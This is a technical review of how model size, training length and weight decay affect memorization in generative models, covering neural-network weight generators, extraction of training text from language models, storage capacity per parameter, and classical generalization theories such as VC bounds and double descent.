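For some kinds of data, neither a different size nor a shorter run helps. *Generative Modeling of Weights* examines generators whose training examples are the weights of other trained networks. One of them, G.pt, produces small networks that classify handwritten digits. Another, HyperDiffusion, produces networks that each encode a three-dimensional shape. The study changed one setting at a time and measured the distance from each generated network to the nearest one in the training set, where a larger distance means more novelty:

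| Setting | G.pt accuracy | G.pt distance | HyperDiffusion shape error | HyperDiffusion distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training networks themselves | 94.4% | 3.64 | 0.026 | 109.5 |
| Default generator | 94.0% | 2.25 | 0.036 | 7.03 |
| One third of the passes | 94.0% | 2.40 | 0.035 | 7.40 |
| Wider | 93.6% | 2.12 | 0.034 | 2.69 |
| Narrower | 93.6% | 2.51 | 0.039 | 22.47 |
| Fewer layers | 86.6% | 3.70 | 0.033 | 3.17 |
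| 20% dropout | 92.5% | 3.13 | 0.034 | 6.08 |
| Noise on the training weights | 92.9% | 2.37 | 0.033 | 3.24 |

Dropout switches off random units during training. The first row shows how far apart the training networks are, which is roughly how far a genuinely new network should be from them.

Width has the expected effect on novelty in both HyperDiffusion and G.pt. Narrowing HyperDiffusion tripled the distance to the nearest training network and made the shapes slightly worse, but the distance was still only a fifth of that between training networks. G.pt reached the target distance only with fewer layers, and its accuracy then fell from 94.0% to 86.6%. In a third generator, Hyper-Representations, the distance stayed between 7.3 and 8.1 under every change, compared with 50 between training networks.

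Shorter training did not help either. With a third as many passes over the training data, G.pt and HyperDiffusion performed as well as before and stayed almost as close to their training examples. Hyper-Representations' accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, and its output was no more novel. These generators, like the grammar model trained on only 256 strings, may never reach a stage of training where their output is both good and original.

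The structure of the data probably contributes to memorization. Reordering the units in a layer changes the list of weights but not the network's function, so one function corresponds to many different training examples. When the researchers added just one randomly reordered copy of each training network to the data, HyperDiffusion no longer produced meaningful shapes.

The study tested dropout and noise as regularizers but did not list weight decay among its changes, so this failure is not evidence against weight decay.

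## Weight decay and model size in language models

Most language models are trained with weight decay, usually with a coefficient of 0.1. Several recent experiments vary the coefficient widely, but nearly all of them measure how well a model predicts text, and very few count how often it copies its training text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training minimises the average over all tokens of

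$$-\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

As with diffusion models, the function that minimises this loss copies the training data. If an opening occurs only once in the training text, the lowest loss comes from giving probability 1 to the token that followed it. A long opening usually occurs in only one passage, so a perfectly fitted model could reproduce the rest of almost any training passage from its opening. Like the unique labels in Gu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the opening identifies which example to return. But those models were trained on each picture thousands of times, while a language model is trained on most passages once or a few times.

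### Extraction and the loss gap

An extraction test gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether the model continues the passage word for word. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the usual test uses an opening of 50 tokens and requires the next 50 to match exactly.

The loss gap is the loss on held-out (validation) text minus the loss on training text. Because both losses are averages over all the text, a few memorized passages hardly affect the gap. Suppose a model trains on 210 billion tokens, divided into 100-token passages, and has a loss of 2.6 on new text. If it predicts one training passage in 10,000 perfectly (210,000 passages in all) and the others no better than new text, the gap is only 0.00026. For comparison, when Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) retrained one model with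 different random seeds in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, its validation loss varied by about 0.008.

A large gap does not prove that a model can recite its training data either, since an exact match requires every token to be right. A model that picks the right token 90% of the time, independently at each position, gets 50 in a row right only 0.5% of the time. At 99% accuracy, it does so 61% of the time. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained some models whose losses separated training passages from new ones almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance), but extraction from those models never succeeded.

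Extraction can also overstate memorization, because a model can predict some text it has never seen. On large training sets without duplicates, Morris and colleagues extracted training passages at almost the same rate as passages the model had never seen. Measuring memorization by extraction therefore requires comparing the rate on training text with the rate on unseen text.

### Stronger decay in a single pass

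In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different amounts of decoupled weight decay. They trained each model for one pass over its text.

| Model | Training tokens | Decay values | Lowest validation loss at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 10 billion | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 billion | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 |
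| Llama-2, 4 billion | 80 billion | 0, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 30 billion | eleven, from 0 to 1.0 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.1 |

They also measured the loss gap for the OLMo-2 models trained on 30 billion tokens, and it shrank steadily as weight decay rose from 0 to 1.0. Validation loss improved up to a decay of 0.6 but worsened between 0.6 and 1.0. The gap kept shrinking over that range, so training loss must have risen even faster, which shows that a smaller gap can come from a worse fit.

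With 210 billion training tokens, the validation loss was 2.6088 at a weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. The two stronger settings raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 1% and 10%. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 61% at 0.1 to 60% at 0.3 and 56% at 1.0. However, after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, both models trained with stronger decay did better than the standard one, and the 0.3 model did best. Han and colleagues call this ability to learn new tasks plasticity, and it is the main subject of their paper.

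The best coefficient probably fell from 0.6 to 0.1 because the run was longer. At the peak learning rate of 0.0004, AdamW's averaging window of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps is about 4,200 steps with a decay of 0.6, or 29% of the shorter run, and 25,000 steps with a decay of 0.1, or 25% of the longer one. In both cases, the best coefficient gives a window of about a quarter of the run. These percentages are rough because the window gets longer as the learning rate falls.

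The same averaging may explain the shrinking gap. Stronger decay removes more of what the model learned from passages early in the run, but has little time to act on what it learned near the end. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, observed this kind of forgetting by planting benchmark questions in the training text and measuring how much more accurately a model answered them than similar held-out questions.

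In a model with 124 million parameters, questions planted 12 times in the training data gave an accuracy advantage of 18 percentage points after about 5 billion training tokens. When the same kind of model trained on about 37 billion tokens, they gave no detectable advantage. In another run, some questions appeared 144 times early in training, and their advantage disappeared after about 12 billion further tokens. Forgetting was faster than weight decay alone would cause, so updates from other text must have contributed. These tests measured accuracy and loss, not whether the model could recite the questions.

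### Much stronger decay for repeated data

Weight decay helps prediction more when a model sees the same text many times. Kim and colleagues trained models repeatedly on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual decay of 0.1, too many passes raised the validation loss even as the training loss kept falling. Increasing the model's size eventually raised the validation loss too, and it was higher for a model with 1.4 billion parameters than for one with 600 million.

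They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size. The last column of this table shows the averaging window for the best settings, calculated using the peak learning rate and about 800 training steps per pass.

| Parameters | Best decay | Learning rate | Passes | Averaging window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.5 passes |
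| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.3 passes |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.4 passes |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.4 passes |

The best weight decay coefficients are 8 to 32 times the usual value. With these coefficients, every increase in model size lowered the validation loss. Kim and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best results at the usual decay.

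For most of training, the tuned models lose much of what they learned from a passage before they see it again. By contrast, the best 300-million-parameter model with a decay of 0.1 had a window of 10,000 steps, longer than its entire run. The learning rate falls to zero by the end of each run, so the models can still retain what they learn in the last passes. This matches how strongly decayed models improved slowly at first and quickly near the end.

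The Gaussian mixture experiments of Ye and colleagues left open whether a wide network with the right decay fits better than a narrower one, and these results help answer that question. The 600-million-parameter model has 24 layers of width 1,024, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 16 layers of width 2,048. The wider model predicted new text worse than the narrower one at a decay of 0.1, but better with tuned decay. The wider model also has more than twice as many parameters, so the gain may not come from width itself.

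Kim and colleagues did not test extraction, and one of their results shows why validation loss is a poor substitute for that test. When they averaged the predictions of several models, the combination worked best if each model had half the weight decay and twice the passes over the data that were best for a single model. Each model overfitted more, but the combined predictions improved. The weight decay that gives the best predictions may therefore not be the one that minimises memorization.

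Later work supports stronger weight decay for repeated data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares decay of 0.1 and 1.0. A decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss at every compute budget when models saw their data once, but greatly reduced overfitting when the data repeated. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that batch size also matters, and includes decay on the token embeddings in its improved recipe.

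The effect of model size on the best coefficient is less clear. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that small models especially need more decay when data repeat, with a coefficient of up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. Kim and colleagues, however, found that larger models need more. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues compared model sizes on the same amount of text, while the other study kept the number of tokens per parameter constant.

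### Whether decay prevents recitation

The most direct test of whether weight decay reduces recall is in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), which planted a random number in the training text of a small recurrent network with 600,000 parameters. It then measured the number's exposure, which is high when the model ranks the number above most others of the same format. An exposure of 3 means that an attacker with access to the model needs about an eighth as many guesses to find the number as an attacker without access. For a nine-digit number, an exposure of about 30 means that the model ranks it first among all one billion candidates.

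The network overfitted when it trained on a small sample of text. Adding an L2 penalty lowered its validation loss but had no effect on the exposure of the planted number. In a run without the penalty, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the loss on test text was lowest. The network had therefore memorized the number before it began to overfit, so stopping training at the lowest test loss would not have protected the number.

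Weight decay may reduce a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. Suppose a model scores two possible tokens, and the correct one scores higher by 4. The correct token then has a probability of 98% and a loss of 0.018. If decay halves the difference in scores, the probability falls to 88% and the loss rises sevenfold, to 0.127. The loss gap would shrink, but the correct token would still be the most probable, so the model would still recite the passage in a test that always takes the most probable token.

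A method that acts on individual examples worked better in the study. This technique, taken from differential privacy, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise. In the most accurate model trained this way, exposure was 2.8, compared with 31.0 under ordinary training, while the test loss rose only from 1.17 to 1.26.

There seems to be no published experiment that varies weight decay in a modern transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and measures extraction. The closest evidence comes from *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), which studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and checkpoints, at sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It counted a passage as memorized if the final model could reproduce 32 tokens exactly from the 32 before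 them.

Their method splits the change in a passage's loss at each training step into contributions from the training examples and from weight decay. For a small step, decay changes the loss $\ell$ on a passage by approximately

$$-\eta\lambda\,\theta\cdot\nabla\ell .$$

If slightly larger weights would lower the loss on a passage, this term is positive, and decay makes the model forget the passage.

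Eichin and colleagues found that weight decay worked against memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data. This effect lasted throughout training and occurred mostly in the lower layers. For memorized passages that appeared five times or fewer, it nearly disappeared in the second half of training. The effect was also weaker in larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay slightly favoured memorization on average.

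This is discouraging for privacy, because personal details may appear only a few times, and decay seems to erode mainly the passages that the model keeps relearning through repetition. But the result may partly reflect the researchers' choice of passages that the final model could still reproduce, since any rare passage that decay had erased would be missing from the memorized group. They also simulated the updates from saved checkpoints, with a single decay coefficient of 0.01 and without the optimiser's momentum. Much stronger decay could have a different effect.

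Another experiment by Eichin and colleagues suggests that recall depends on relatively few weights. In the model with 1 billion parameters, they set about 0.002% of the weights outside the embeddings to zero. None of the memorized passages could then be extracted, and other text was little affected. They chose the weights by how much each had helped the model learn those passages. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all weights at the same rate, so it cannot target these few.

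### How much text a model can store

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues studied extraction across language models of different sizes. *ParaPO* (2025) summarises this line of work as showing that larger models memorize more and that repeated passages are easier to memorize. Bordt and colleagues saw the same pattern with planted questions. In models trained on 7 billion tokens, four repetitions gave an advantage of 5 percentage points at 124 million parameters and 20 points at 1.6 billion.

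Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random tokens. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. They calculated the number of bits stored by subtracting the data's length after compression with the model's predictions from its original length in bits. As the dataset grew, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

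Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. One token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. It could memorize a dataset of 20,000 sequences completely, but with 360,000 sequences it would have only about 70 bits for each, or roughly six tokens.

The same calculation for ordinary text needs an estimate of how many bits a token carries. A loss of 3.43 corresponds to about 5 bits per token, and a loss of 2.61 to about 3.8. Applied to the models above, this gives:

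| Model and training text | Storage, billion bits | Text, billion bits | Storage divided by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, 200 million tokens | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 300 million, 200 million tokens | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 600 million, 200 million tokens | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 billion, 200 million tokens | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 1.5 billion, 210 billion tokens | 5.4 | 790 | 0.007 |

The first four rows show the models of Kim and colleagues. The two largest had more than enough capacity to store all of their training text, and they needed the strongest decay. The OLMo-2 model in the last row could store less than 1% of its training text and predicted best with a decay of only 0.1.

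These ratios are uncertain, partly because estimates of storage differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model could barely store its 200 million tokens. Morris and colleagues did not test whether weight decay changes the limit.

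A model may still recite training text when its dataset far exceeds its capacity. At 3.8 bits per token, a 50-token continuation carries about 190 bits, so the storage in the last row could still hold more than 28 million of them. Models also spread their storage unevenly over real text. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more deduplicated text than it could store, and it memorized passages with rare tokens best. It could recite one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

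Most of these studies compare models of different total size, so they cannot separate the effect of width from that of parameter count. Morris and colleagues varied width at a fixed depth. When they increased the width of two-layer models from 32 to 256, storage rose from 0.33 million to 7.8 million bits, but the number of parameters grew almost as much, and storage per parameter stayed between 3.6 and 3.9 bits. Models of similar size but different shape also stored similar amounts. One with a single layer of width 256 stored 3.83 million bits in 1.33 million parameters, and one with four layers of width 128 stored 3.75 million bits in 1.06 million parameters. In these small transformers, a narrower network stores less mainly because it has fewer parameters, and adding layers can make up for the lost width.

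## How the findings compare with classical accounts of generalization

Morris and colleagues found that the amount of text their small transformers could store depended mostly on the number of parameters. The oldest theory of generalization in neural networks also starts from the number of parameters. It concerns classifiers, which assign a label to each input, as do the later theories that emphasise small weights or explain why very large networks predict well. None of these theories addresses the copying of training data, so they need some adaptation to apply to generative models.

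### Counting weights

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points that do not lie on one line into any two groups, but they cannot do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, studied networks of threshold units, which output only $-1$ or $+1$. They proved that a network with $P$ weights and $U$ such units has a VC dimension of at most $2P\log_2(eU)$. Suppose it classifies at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of its $n$ training examples correctly, and

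$$n\;\ge\;\frac{32P}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{32U}{\varepsilon}.$$

The network will then almost certainly be right on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples. Baum and Haussler thought the constant was far too large and suggested about $P/\varepsilon$ examples, which is ten per weight for 90% accuracy.

If a network's capacity is measured by its number of parameters, a narrower network should need less data to generalize, and weight decay should make no difference unless it sets weights to exactly zero, which it rarely does. Experiments support the direction of the width prediction. Wider U-Nets copied more training images in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Gu and colleagues. In the Gaussian-mixture experiments in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, wide networks did best only with the larger training set.

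The numbers fit less well. EDM has about 56 million weights, so by the rule of thumb it would need 560 million training pictures, but it copied nothing when trained on 50,000. The mismatch shrinks if each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture counts as a separate target. By that count, EDM had 2.7 targets per weight, while the basic U-Net that copied 1,000 pictures had 0.09. The theorem covers yes-or-no labels and does not justify this way of counting, but the count does put the two cases in the right order.

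The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition, so a network trained on less data than it specifies may still generalize. Baum and Haussler proved a partial converse for networks with one hidden layer. With fewer than about $P/\varepsilon$ examples, every learning algorithm fails on some distributions, though these may not include the distribution of photographs.

A bigger problem is that the VC dimension depends on the architecture and doesn't change during training. Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Nets generated good new images well before they began to copy training images, but their VC dimension was the same at both points. The VC dimension also doesn't explain why adding blocks to a U-Net eventually reduced copying.

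### Small weights in a large network

Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, worked out what decay does in a linear network. Their network learns from a "teacher", another linear network with weights $u$, whose answers contain random errors of variance $s^2$. Let $A$ be the strength of one direction in the training inputs, and $u$ the teacher's weight in that direction. With decay $\lambda$, the expected squared error of the learned weight is

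$$\frac{\lambda^2u^2+s^2A}{(\lambda+A)^2}.$$

The first term comes from shrinking the weight too much, and the second from fitting the teacher's errors. The minimum lies at $\lambda=s^2/u^2$ for any strength $A$. With $u^2=1$ and $s^2=0.2$, the best decay is 0.2:

| Strength A | Error without decay | Error with decay 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.95 |

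Weight decay helps almost entirely in directions that are weak in the training inputs. If a direction never occurs in those inputs, a network trained without decay keeps its arbitrary initial weight there, and even a tiny decay removes that weight.

Krogh and Hertz also tested weight decay on a network with about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words. A decay of 0.00008 clearly lowered the squared error on new words and, to a somewhat lesser extent, the share of wrong sounds. Values of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave similar results, so the setting did not need precise tuning.

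For a diffusion model, the best decay under the formula depends on whether the teacher is the empirical score or the true score. Training constantly redraws the added noise, so it averages out, and Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues show that what remains around the empirical score is exponentially small in the dimension of the data. If the empirical score is the teacher, $s^2$ is therefore close to zero and the best decay is close to none, which makes sense because the goal is then to copy the training examples. If the true score is the teacher, the errors are the differences between the empirical and true scores. These stay fixed however long training lasts, so decay could help. But the formula cannot supply the right coefficient, because it assumes independent errors and these depend on where the training examples lie.

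Krogh and Hertz still expected poor generalization from a nonlinear network with more weights than examples. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, argued that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. The bound also appears in a shorter conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*. It covers networks of $L$ layers whose units have a bounded, smooth response, and it assumes that the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most $A$. For $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

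$$\text{error on new data}\;\lesssim\;\text{share of training examples without a clear margin}\;+\;(cA)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}} ,$$

where $c$ is a constant. An example has a clear margin if the output has the right sign and exceeds a chosen size.

This bound does not depend on the number of units. Halving $A$ in a two-layer network cuts the second term to an eighth, the same reduction as using 64 times as much data. In a four-layer network, it cuts the term by a factor of about a thousand. A very wide network with strong decay could therefore generalize as well as a narrow one, and Bartlett took this as support for weight decay and early stopping.

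The guarantee has two conditions that are hard to meet together. First, the network must still fit its training examples clearly, but decay strong enough to stop copying on CIFAR-10 made the FID several times worse. Second, the sum $A$ must stay fixed as the network widens, and ordinary decay does not ensure this because it penalises squared weights. Under the common initialisation for ReLU networks, the absolute weights into a unit add up to about 18 with 256 inputs and about 36 with 1,024. In a four-layer network, that doubling alone would multiply the second term by about a thousand.

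Kim and colleagues' language models fit Bartlett's account most closely, since every increase in model size helped once weight decay was much stronger than usual. The account fits image U-Nets less well, because normalization layers cancel the effect of many weights' size, and because a deep network's output can change sharply enough with its input to copy training images even when no layer has large weights.

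### Classifiers that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random label and trained standard classifiers on them. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million weights, fitted all 50,000 random labels but classified 9.78% of test pictures correctly, which is chance level. When trained on the true labels, the same network classified about 86% of test pictures correctly.

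This result undermines any explanation based on the richness of the architecture alone. A common measure of richness, the Rademacher complexity, is the average success of a family of functions $h$ at matching random signs $\varsigma_i=\pm1$:

$$\mathbb E_{\varsigma}\Big[\sup_h\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varsigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big].$$

If the family can match any signs, the value is close to its maximum of 1, and the resulting bound is too loose to rule out any test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why such a family cannot be simple. In a simple family, training and test error would have to be close. Random labels force the test error up, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was almost zero.

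Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that is only about 103,000 weights.

They also switched weight decay on and off:

| Network and data | Accuracy measured on | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Test set | 85.75% | 86.03% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Test set | 76.07% | 77.36% |
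| Inception v3, ImageNet | Test set | 59.80% | 67.18% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet with random labels | Training set | 95.20% | 87.81% |

Without data augmentation, weight decay helped a little on CIFAR-10 and more on ImageNet, but it did not stop Inception v3 from fitting most of a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error".

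The conclusion that weight decay is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent memorization also holds for diffusion models at ordinary settings. EDM trained without decay copied nothing from the full CIFAR-10 set, so decay was not necessary there. When Gu and colleagues trained on 1,000 pictures, about 92% of the outputs were copies at every decay value up to 0.001, so those values were not sufficient. Much stronger decay did stop the copying in their experiments. Zhang and colleagues only compared training with and without decay, and in one case decay was enough to keep a small AlexNet from memorizing random labels.

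The classifiers had to store random labels as outputs. Gu and colleagues instead gave their diffusion models random labels as inputs, which made stored pictures easier to retrieve.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

Large networks often predict better than classical theory suggests, even after fitting their training data exactly. Marion and Wu attribute the explanation to work on double descent by Belkin and colleagues (2019) and on benign overfitting by Bartlett and colleagues (2020).

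In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak where the model is just large enough to fit its training data, and then falls again. At the peak, essentially only one setting of the weights fits the data, and those weights may have to be huge to reproduce the random errors in the labels. In a larger model, many settings fit the data exactly, and training tends to find one with small weights.

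Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, showed that a well-chosen L2 penalty can remove the peak. One of their examples is linear regression with 500 inputs, a true coefficient vector of length 1 and label noise of variance 0.25. There the peak appears as the amount of data changes. Standard formulas for this setting give the following test errors:

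| Training examples | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 490 | 13.9 | 0.65 |
| 510 | 14.1 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Without a penalty, going from 250 to 490 examples makes the predictions far worse. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, with the best penalty, more data always helps when inputs vary equally in all directions. The best penalty is the same noise-to-signal ratio that Krogh and Hertz had derived. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that, in a related linear model, larger models are never worse than smaller ones once the penalty is tuned.

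The results were much the same for five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. Test error peaked at an intermediate width when weight decay was absent or too weak, but fell almost steadily as width increased with the best decay for each width. No single coefficient was best at every width. So for classifiers, width and decay work well together, and judging either with the other fixed can be misleading.

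Tuning the penalty does not always work, though. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case with one clean input and one very noisy input, where a second training example slightly raised the lowest achievable error, from below 8.157 to above 8.179. The noisy input needs a strong penalty and the clean one a weak penalty, but both share one coefficient. Weight decay in a diffusion model involves a similar compromise, because directions with different variance need different amounts of decay.

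George and colleagues' random-feature diffusion models showed double descent with a single noise draw per training example, but not with unlimited draws. A fixed draw acts like a label error, which a large model can fit without changing its output elsewhere, whereas fresh draws cover the whole neighbourhood of each example.

The temporary loss of quality that Marion and Wu saw during training is a different kind of double descent, because classical overfitting would have made the network perform better on training pictures than on held-out ones. They suspected that the network learned different noise levels at different speeds, but they found no meaningful pattern when they broke the loss down by noise level.

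Benign overfitting means fitting even the errors in the training labels without losing accuracy on new inputs. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues describe how this happens in kernel regression. The fitted function splits into a smooth part, which captures the real pattern, and narrow spikes at the training points, which absorb the label errors. New inputs almost never land on these spikes. The nonlinear part of the kernel acts on the smooth part like a ridge penalty, so some regularization remains even when the explicit penalty is zero.

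In denoising, this built-in penalty disappears. The nonlinear part of the kernel instead averages the output over the noisy versions of each example, and the smooth part no longer captures the real pattern once the model overfits.

### Why an exact fit ruins a generator

A classifier's training set fixes its output at a finite number of points. Infinitely many functions pass through those points, and some are also right nearly everywhere else. A vanishingly small weight decay selects the smallest weights that give zero training error, so it can improve a classifier without worsening its fit to the training data.

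In denoising, only the empirical score minimizes the training loss, because Gaussian noise can carry a training example to any point and the loss therefore sets a target at every input. If a network can represent that function and is trained to convergence, a vanishing weight decay can change its weights but not the function it computes. To prevent copying, decay has to keep the training loss above its minimum. The amount needed depends on the model. Very little was enough in the kernel theory, but 0.001 was too little for the U-Nets.

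Ye and colleagues point out that generalization bounds for the empirical score also average over noised new data, whereas the gap in training loss between the true and empirical scores is an average over noised training examples. Existing bounds therefore do not measure how strongly the training loss favours copying.

### A million labels or fifty thousand pictures

Gu and colleagues point out that Inception v3, with under 25 million parameters, can almost memorize the labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, whereas EDM, with more than twice as many parameters, did not copy any of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10.

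The classifier has much less to store than the generative network. A random choice among 1,000 labels carries about 10 bits, so the labels that Inception v3 fitted amount to about 12 million bits, or half a bit per parameter. The CIFAR-10 pictures contain 154 million numbers. Even a crude copy with one bit per number would take 154 million bits, or nearly three bits per EDM parameter.

The explanation is partly storage and partly retrieval, because EDM reproduced tens of thousands of these pictures once each had its own label. A classifier receives the complete picture and only has to label it, while an unlabelled diffusion model has to produce a picture from noise.

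Classifiers and diffusion models also differ in the timing of memorization. Zhang and colleagues found that fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. In Bonnaire and colleagues' diffusion models, the delay between generating good images and copying training images grew in proportion to the size of the training set. Early stopping is therefore much more effective for diffusion models, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw no potential benefit from it for their CIFAR-10 classifiers.

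### Capacity or training time

Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to capacity. Gu and colleagues suggested that EDM lacks the capacity to memorize all of CIFAR-10, and their measurements are the best evidence for that view. As they widened a U-Net, the largest training set it could copy grew almost in proportion to its number of parameters. Copying fell steeply on larger sets, even with longer training. The Gaussian mixtures of Buchanan et al. also began to copy at a model size proportional to the size of the training set.

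Marion and Wu reply that the networks in standard use can memorize, but that training ends before they do. They also object to any single ratio of model size to data, because a larger model and a smaller dataset both raise the ratio but had opposite effects on the best pictures. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved the best pictures, although neither changes the number of parameters or examples.

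This is a convincing case against using one ratio to predict image quality. It is a weaker case against capacity as an explanation of copying, since model size and dataset size both shifted the onset of copying in the direction that a capacity account predicts. Classical theory also divides error into two parts rather than relying on a single ratio. One part comes from what the network cannot represent, which a larger network reduces, and the other comes from limited data. The theory is therefore consistent with image quality improving with both larger models and larger datasets.

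The classical account leaves out training time. It describes the best fit within a family of functions, and for a large diffusion model that fit reproduces the training images. The model generates good pictures earlier in training, and Marion and Wu argue that theorists should now study what the network learns in that period. They caution that their experiments were of intermediate scale, so some of the findings may not hold for much larger models.

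### Whether rare examples have to be memorized

Feldman argued in 2020 that a classifier sometimes needs to memorize to be accurate, although this report has so far presented memorization as a fault to remove. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* restates his argument and extends it to diffusion models.

Real data contain many rare kinds of example. For a training set of size $n$, many have a frequency of about $1/n$, so each often appears exactly once. The learning algorithm cannot determine whether such an example is an outlier, which is useless to memorize, or the only representative of a kind that will appear again in new data. Memorizing it does little harm in the first case and improves accuracy in the second.

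Suppose a training set of 50,000 pictures is drawn from a population with 5,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. Together these kinds make up 10% of new pictures, and about 37% of them appear exactly once in the training set. If a classifier ignores single examples and gets those kinds wrong, it loses 3.7 percentage points of accuracy. Strong weight decay or a narrow network could cause this kind of loss, because both limit how closely a network can fit a single example.

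The argument is weaker for a generator. A classifier can use a memorized picture to label other pictures of the same kind, but a generator that has memorized a picture and cannot vary it can only return a copy.

Shah and colleagues add that high noise merges rare kinds of picture with common ones, so remembering single examples no longer helps. They conclude that memorization is needed only at low noise, where the model fills in fine detail. Their training method adds noise to each picture once and, above that noise level, trains the network only on these noisy versions. On 300 photographs of faces, ordinary training did not achieve one of the best available trade-offs between copying and FID, so at least some of its copying was unnecessary.

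Below the chosen noise level, however, the method trains as usual. A network that matched the empirical score exactly at these levels would still move every sample to a training picture. The method therefore depends on the network being smoother than the empirical score, and Shah and colleagues offer this as a conjecture.

If they are right, ordinary weight decay is an imprecise remedy, because a diffusion model uses the same weights at every noise level. Decay that prevents memorization at high noise may also remove detail that the model needs at low noise.

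Models do not always memorize rare examples most readily. Morris and colleagues' language model tended to memorize passages with rare tokens, but the image models of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues copied typical faces first.
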